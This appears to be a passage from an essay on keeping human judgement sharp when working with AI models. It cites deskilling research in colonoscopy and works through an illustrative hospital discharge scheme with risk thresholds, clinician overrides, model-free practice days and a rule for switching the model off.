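People can override a model well only if they can still do the work themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from about 28% to 22%.

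The fall is worrying because the doctors were experienced and had used the AI for only a few months. But with 1,443 examinations, the true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points. The study was also a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It didn't measure skill directly, and it can't show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice.

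How a system helps people may also matter. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) is an opinion article that describes the author's own research, in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong advice, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after using a system for a long time.

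An organisation can test its staff's judgement by having them decide some cases without the model, and by planting wrong recommendations among practice cases. Airport security does something similar when it adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the model decides better than staff do, however, working without it leads to worse decisions. Using past cases for practice reduces this harm, although staff may try harder when they know they are being tested.

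### A hospital discharge from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants a model to help decide which patients can go home today. The evidence for the steps comes from separate studies, so the hospital would have to test the steps together. The numbers here are illustrative.

The hospital wants patients to recover safely at home. The model predicts the risk that a patient will return as an emergency or die within seven days. Staff have written down what this leaves out, including the strain on relatives, falls the patient doesn't report, and people waiting for the bed. The hospital counts a serious problem after an early discharge as 20 times as bad as a needless extra night, and assumes the extra night would prevent the problem. A patient should then stay if the risk is above 1/21, or about 5%.

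Running a model like this silently is practical. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a children's hospital that ran a length-of-stay model silently for six months, over 1,052 admissions. The hospital in this example also runs its model silently for six months, while doctors make 4,000 discharge decisions. The doctors disagree with the model about 500 patients. The table shows how these patients did and the total loss from sending them home or keeping them. In a crowded week, an extra night counts as a loss of 2 because somebody else needs the bed.

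| Disputed patients | Number | Serious problems | Loss if sent home | Loss if kept, normal week | Loss if kept, crowded week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommended another night, doctor sent them home | 200 | 16 | 320 | 184 | 368 |
| Model recommended discharge, doctor kept them | 300 | 24 | 480 | 276 | 552 |

In a normal week, it is better to keep both groups, so either the model or the doctor should be able to delay a discharge. In a crowded week, the threshold rises to about 9%, and it is better to send both groups home. The hospital has to decide in advance who can declare a week crowded, or managers will change the rule whenever they want to free a bed.

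The second row is less reliable than the first. Nobody knows what would have happened to those 300 patients at home, so the hospital counted the ones who needed urgent treatment during the extra night.

In 100 of the 300 cases, the doctors had named a fact that the model lacked, and 15 of these patients (15%) had a serious problem. In the other 200, the doctors had only felt uneasy, and nine patients (4.5%) had a serious problem. A delay based on a named fact is therefore worth accepting even in a crowded week, when the threshold is 9%. The rate for unease alone is just below the normal threshold, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The hospital decides to allow each ward ten delays a month based on unease alone. After that, staff can still ask a senior doctor to look at the patient.

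Next the hospital decides which patients need a doctor's review. The model estimated a risk below 2% for 2,400 of the 4,000 patients. Spending ten minutes on each of them would take doctors 400 hours and perhaps prevent three serious problems, which would reduce the total loss by 60. If ten minutes of a doctor's time counts as a loss of 0.05, the reviews would add a loss of 120, twice what they prevent, so these patients can go home after a nurse's check. For patients with a risk between 2% and 10%, a doctor records her own decision before she sees the model's. Above 10%, the patient stays unless a senior doctor and a second clinician both sign a reason for discharge.

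The hospital collects private information through the nurse's check. She asks every patient who will be at home tonight, whether they can manage the stairs and whether they have their medicines. The model gives one man a risk of 3%, but the nurse learns that his daughter has had to leave and that the lift in his building is broken, so she enters an increase of 6 percentage points. Past adjustments of this kind have turned out to be worth about half of what nurses entered, so the hospital adds 3, which brings his risk to 6%. At that risk he should stay in hospital. But the nurse also asks whether someone could visit him that evening, and a social worker finds a carer. Going home with a carer, an option the model did not include, brings his risk back to about 3% and is better than either staying or going home without one, so he goes home.

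Any member of staff, the patient or a relative can also stop a discharge at any risk level by saying what worries them. A senior doctor must answer within two hours. The hospital logs each stop and counts how many proved unnecessary, because too many of those would delay answers to the others.

Doctors also spend one day in ten making decisions without seeing the model's recommendations. The model still runs, and alerts a senior doctor if a patient with a risk above 10% is about to leave. If the doctors' own decisions get worse from one quarter to the next, the hospital gives them more days without the recommendations.

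Finally, the hospital sets a rule for switching the model off. If the model predicted 40 serious problems in a quarter among patients who went home and 60 occurred, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. The model then goes back to running silently while somebody looks for the cause, which could be a new kind of patient or just a changed file format. Until they find it, doctors decide every discharge themselves.
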